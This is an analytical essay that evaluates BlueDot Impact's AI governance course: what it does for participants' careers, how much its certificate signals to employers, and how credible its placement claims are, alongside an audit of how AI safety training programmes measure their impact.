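By this point, the lawyer has got most of what they needed from outside the course. This is a common complaint about introductory AI governance courses. The developers of Deep Dive, a more advanced AI policy course, found that many learners were unsure how to continue after the basics. They knew the main ideas but not enough about international regulation or geopolitics to work on either.

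Deep Dive has eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, followed by at least three weeks on a project. Its developers tried it with one group and were pleased with the papers the students wrote. They had an interest in promoting the course, but the experienced BlueDot facilitator who named "what next?" as participants' biggest difficulty had noticed much the same thing.

BlueDot says Frontier AI Governance is for choosing a direction, and that specialisation comes afterwards, through fellowships, grants and other programmes. This is reasonable, because six units cannot turn someone into an expert on export controls, and a participant who discovers that they dislike policy work has lost only about 40 hours. BlueDot also intends to advise exceptional participants and connect them with jobs, fellowships and funding, according to its 2026 advertisement for someone to run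 the course, as summarised on the *Opportunities Board*.

An "exceptional" participant may get an introduction, but the rest leave with a plan and a short list of selective fellowships. One of BlueDot's career transition grants can pay someone's rent while they learn about chip controls, but they still have to find a mentor and a question worth working on. BlueDot's answer is therefore convincing for people who win a fellowship or already know what they want to study, but much less convincing for the others.

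### Whether everyone should go to BlueDot

In 2025, people who run local AI safety groups objected to the common advice that newcomers and organisers should "just" use BlueDot. They argued that this discouraged people from starting their own courses. BlueDot sometimes turns away good applicants, especially those who write poor applications, and a local group could teach some of them. Running a group also gives organisers useful experience and can lead to new organisations, as BlueDot's own history shows.

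The argument has become stronger since, because the governance course's acceptance rate has fallen from 47% in March 2025, by the critics' figure, to just over half that in the first half of 2026. But the critics still thought BlueDot was right for most people most of the time, particularly experienced professionals, who might not enjoy being the only one among students elsewhere.

Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, agreed with much of this. He thought it was a mistake to give up on a project because somebody else was doing something similar, and said he would welcome a serious rival, as Adidas and Puma had pushed each other to improve. Another person replied that experts often send newcomers to BlueDot's public reading list, but much less often to the course itself. The same person doubted that AI safety needed local groups, because the problem is the same everywhere, but made an exception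 for governance.

That exception supports the critics' case here. Laws, political parties and hiring rules differ between capitals, and a good organiser in Brussels or Ottawa can explain them and make introductions. But a local course is hard to maintain. AIGS says it lacks the capacity to keep its Canadian material up to date. AI Safety Montréal avoids most of that work by using BlueDot's curriculum with local facilitators, who also welcome questions in French. For a small group, this is probably the most practical arrangement.

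### Researchers and people in mid-career

The full-time AI safety fellowships that come after the course mostly train researchers. In 2025, critics could find only three, out of more than 20, for people who wanted to do other work, and they argued that this gives former researchers an advantage even for management jobs. GovAI says operations and communications staff, programme managers and people who deal directly with policymakers are now among the most sought-after in the field.

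Someone who hires in AI safety replied that it is easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach a manager the technical background. That is a good argument for a technical team but a weaker one for a job that is mostly persuading officials. The gap has also narrowed a little since 2025. GovAI has its Applied Track, and ML4Good accepts people interested in operations, media and field-building as well as policy.

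Fellowships are harder for people with a career and a family to take up. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that established professionals will rarely leave a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no guaranteed work afterwards. It praises BlueDot's career transition grants but says people need a reason to move before they will apply for one. It proposes seeking out people with strong records, inviting them to a short workshop, and then offering grants and help finding a role or a co-founder. A recent two-day event for champion debaters followed this model and had no application process.

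One commenter was sceptical because they thought a difficult route selects for people who are really committed. But they admitted that family responsibilities could stop even these people.

Some programmes already make allowances. GovAI sometimes adjusts its fellowship for exceptional senior candidates who ask. Horizon's online Career Accelerator, which runs from September to May, is for people who want to keep studying or need support while they change fields. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), this support can include money and connections for mid-career professionals during a transition of 3 to 12 months.

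## What the course shows employers and whether it changes careers

Most people who take the course will put it on their CV. Employers may learn something about a candidate from this even if the course changed nothing, because BlueDot may have picked people who would have done well anyway. The course may also change the direction of someone's career without making them more attractive to employers.

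### How much the certificate tells an employer

A credential works as a hiring signal when people who would be good at the job are more likely to have it than people who would be bad at it. This can happen because the provider rejects most applicants, or because the credential takes so much effort to earn that only able or committed people get it.

By that standard, Frontier AI Governance looks like a weak signal. It is free and short, and BlueDot has thousands of alumni across its courses. Most people who start a BlueDot course also finish it, so finishing does little to set a participant apart. One of the founders put the average completion rate at about 75% in 2024, when the rate for courses on Coursera, a large online platform, was often as low as 20%.

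Getting in is harder, but BlueDot Impact says most of the governance applicants it rejects are not bad candidates. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who had already started working on the subject. In a 2024 review of an earlier round, BlueDot Impact found that four mistakes explained 92% of rejections from the governance course. The most common were giving a vague account of how the applicant would use the course (37%) and misunderstanding what it was about (32%). A place on the course is therefore some evidence that a person understands the field and has a plan, but much weaker evidence that they can analyse a bill or persuade a minister.

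All this is an inference from how the course works, and employers have spoken more favourably of BlueDot. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* covers 38 people who run organisations in the field and answered questions about hiring, including how newcomers should build their skills. Among the programmes that several of them named, BlueDot's courses came first, ahead of Talos, GovAI's fellowships and MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that several respondents also thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone enough knowledge of AI to get hired outside technical research, provided the person was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience.

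The condition matters because these employers would still choose between candidates on talent and experience, while the course removes a reason to reject someone. BlueDot may also have come first partly because it has far more alumni than any fellowship on the list, so more of the 38 would have met some of them.

The course gives employers one less reason to reject an applicant, which helps people from outside the field most. In recent interviews about moving into AI safety in mid-career, five people involved in hiring described screening for shared values with questions that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. A diplomat with 20 years' experience could easily do badly on those questions, and would probably do better after six weeks in a BlueDot group.

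MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Their organisations had too few senior people to train newcomers, so a bad hire was a serious problem. Most of the interviews were about technical work, though a think tank with eight staff has the same problem. MATS also has an interest in this finding, because its own fellowship produces this kind of reference.

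MATS had fewer interviews about governance jobs, and in these the main gap was direct experience of government. Interviewees said many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how policy gets made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. They also thought taking part in a real policy process was far more valuable than a policy project alone. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports something similar. Hiring managers wanted people who care about AI risk and can lead work independently, with either years of experience or a few impressive projects behind them. Six weeks of evening reading can help candidates show that they care about AI risk.

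### Better evidence from the same course

Graduates can show employers their writing as well as the certificate. The best figures on the quality of participants' work come from BlueDot's technical course on AI alignment, so they are only a rough guide to the governance course. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project, for which the course allowed about 20 hours. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, or 28% of all participants, up from 15% in the previous round.

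An employer who knew only that someone had taken that course could not tell whether that person was in the 28%, but could find out in a few minutes by reading their project. A governance graduate's published article is useful in the same way, and it belongs well above the certificate on a CV.

Jones also listed the skills that hiring managers had told BlueDot newcomers lacked: critical thinking, clear writing and the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. He thought the alignment course was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job of teaching them. The current governance course has participants write much more often, so it may do better, but BlueDot has published no similar review of it.

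Leading discussions is a stronger signal to employers than attending them. By 2024, BlueDot Impact was choosing facilitators by watching them lead a mock discussion, then training them and having each lead five to ten courses. Facilitators also get to know BlueDot's staff, who can give them references. According to a BlueDot Impact job advertisement, Luke Drago began as a participant in the governance course, later joined the staff, and redesigned the curriculum in his first month there. Newcomers may have to wait until they have a job in AI governance before they can facilitate.

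BlueDot Impact also invites graduates to join an alumni community where they can hear about jobs and find collaborators. On its home page, it says that hiring managers at all the major AI companies and governments recruit from this community, but it names none of them. The claim could mean that employers come to BlueDot looking for candidates, or only that they have hired some of its alumni.

The claim is probably partly true. In 2025, BlueDot Impact wanted to hire a governance specialist who would spend 30% of their time on placement, which included getting to know hiring managers and introducing graduates to them. Such introductions are valuable, but they have little to do with the certificate.

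### BlueDot's placement figures

BlueDot's main evidence that it changes careers is a one-sentence claim that 25% of graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course. The claim was on its site in the spring of 2026, and BlueDot was still making it on 15 November. The figure covers all of BlueDot's courses, and there is no separate placement rate for governance.

BlueDot does not say what counts as an impactful role, how many graduates it asked, or whether it includes people who already had such a role when they applied. Its other claims do little to clarify this. In a 2025 job advertisement, it said that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates worked in high-impact jobs. In 2026, it said on its technical course page that it had trained more than 10,000 people, with "100s" now working on making AI go well, whereas 25% of 10,000 would be 2,500. All three statements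 could be true if BlueDot counts different jobs each time, or if the 25% applies only to recent courses, but nobody outside the organisation can check.

Individual stories are easier to believe, but they can't show how common such experiences are. One former economist, quoted in BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Operations Bootcamp*, says a BlueDot course helped them get a job in the UK government's AI Directorate.

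The most detailed evidence is again about alignment. BlueDot Impact followed up the 342 people it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, from 450 applications, and published the results as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). From the application forms, it judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for all 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent out a survey. It concluded that 123 (36%) were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, though it gives the figure as 37%.

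That is an increase of 105 people. Of these, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot says the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

If the course really changed the careers of only those 20 people, they make up about 6% of those who received an offer. At BlueDot's stated cost of £440 per student, that is roughly £7,500 per changed career, which would be very cheap. But even this smaller number depends on BlueDot's own reading of old application forms and of its survey of people it had taught for free. Interest in AI safety also rose sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway.

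BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who received no offer. The course would look impressive if 10% of them had also ended up in AI safety, but not if 30% had. When the review came out, readers also complained that BlueDot seemed to equate working on AI safety with having an impact.

The 2022 results are also weak evidence about today's governance course. BlueDot accepted about three-quarters of applicants then, but was accepting only about a quarter of governance applicants in early 2026. The courses also differ in subject, length, teaching and the jobs their participants want.

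### An audit of 17 programmes

BlueDot is not unusual in this. In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 of the field's training programmes publish about their results. The programmes included BlueDot, MATS, Talos, ERA and Horizon. The specialist used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the programme's own pages.

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison between its participants and anyone else, such as rejected applicants. None had decided before a course began what it would count as success. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their figures, and one gave the full cost of each outcome. Programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without the programme, had only asked the participants about it.

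The specialist picked out BlueDot's 25% claim because it came with no definition, denominator or method, even though BlueDot had raised $35 million. The criticism is fair, and the missing detail is a little surprising because BlueDot had published its sample, methods and cost per student two years earlier. AI Safety Camp, which runs on a small fraction of BlueDot's budget, was the only one of the 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Someone from MATS suggested that the camp did so because it had struggled to raise money and needed the evidence.

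Asking participants whether the course changed their careers is a poor substitute for a comparison, because the people who apply are already interested. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would often have found another way into the field. One of BlueDot's founders made the same point about its courses in 2024, concluding that a course provider will "never know" which steps people took because of the course.

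The evaluation specialist thought programmes could use their existing records to find out, at least roughly, whether they change people's careers. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar, so if those with 71 are much more likely to be working full-time in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and education researchers and economists use it often. Programmes could do this without a survey, since most people's jobs are on LinkedIn, but they would need consent or another legal basis for reusing the applications. Many would also have to combine their data, because a cohort of 15 or even 60 has too few people near the cutoff.

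BlueDot has enough applicants to compare those it accepts with those it rejects, which smaller programmes do not, and by 2024 it was already automatically checking applicants against set criteria. The governance course would still be hard to study this way. Most of its rejected applicants had wanted a different kind of course, so only those who narrowly missed a place would make a fair comparison. Some of them would read the whole syllabus on their own, as BlueDot allows, or reapply and get in. The study would therefore mostly measure what the live discussions, feedback and contacts add to the readings, which is what someone deciding whether to apply or just read the syllabus needs to know.

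### The replies

MATS's reply was mainly about speed. It said that it exists to get talented people into the field as quickly as possible, that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that it does not want to use its mentors' time on weaker fellows for the sake of an experiment. This is a reasonable objection to another commenter's proposal to choose participants by lottery, but not to the near-miss comparison, which uses old applications and delays nobody. The same records could also show whether participants found work sooner.

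A colleague at ML4Good said the organization runs each bootcamp mostly for the three best participants, who may go on to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff would leave those three out. The evaluation specialist replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and telling which matters more would require data on strong applicants who did not take part.

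Others said that screening is useful even if a programme changes nobody's career, because finding good candidates for employers could save them weeks of searching. The specialist agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what the search would otherwise have required. But this defence depends on the certificate being a strong signal, so it works better for a fellowship whose staff watch 20 people for three months than for BlueDot's course.

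Funders may have unpublished evidence about the course's results. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving has carried out detailed private studies of MATS's results, and it may have done the same for BlueDot. Such studies could justify a grant, but applicants can't use them because they aren't public.

ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. BlueDot does not seem to have responded publicly. No post on its blog up to 11 November 2026 has a title that suggests a response, and the 25% claim was still on its home page on 15 November.

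### What a 25% placement rate could mean

A placement rate can be much higher than the course's effect on careers. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people complete the course and 25 of them get AI governance jobs within six months, a placement rate of 25%. If 20 of the 25 would have got such jobs anyway, because they already had the right degree, a relevant job or a fellowship offer, then the course changed the careers of five people. Its counterfactual effect is five percentage points.

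The other 20 may still have benefited. If the course got each of them into work six months earlier, they gained ten years of work in total. But BlueDot can't show this with a placement rate either, since the rate would be 25% whether the course sped up all 20 or none.

BlueDot Impact's admissions policy makes a gap of this kind likely. BlueDot says it wants people who have a good chance of ending up in the institutions that govern frontier AI, and who will act on the course within six months. This is sensible if the goal is to support promising people, and it makes a place on the course more impressive to an employer. But many participants chosen this way would have done well without the course, so the placement rate becomes a weaker measure of BlueDot's teaching as its selection improves.

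The number shrinks further when we consider whom employers would have hired otherwise. Each of the five people in the example took a job that somebody else might have filled. If four of the employers had an equally good second candidate, the course has added one worker to the field. The four runners-up might then find other jobs in AI governance, which would raise the number again, or they might give up and work elsewhere. Although a single question would be enough, hardly anyone has asked employers what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied.

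For junior jobs, there often seems to be a good second candidate. One organisation told interviewers it had received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. Another hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, many of them from programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Its figure for governance and policy fellowships, in the mid-hundreds, was only a guess.

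Even when many people apply for a job, the runner-up may be weaker than the person hired. Some of the same organisations leave jobs open for months, and some found that candidates with impressive CVs did badly when they tried the actual work. In governance, the review found signs of a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who understand both the technology and the policy, though it had little recent public information to draw on. If that is right, the course probably adds more by persuading an experienced civil servant or engineer to move into AI governance than by helping a recent graduate who was already applying for fellowships.
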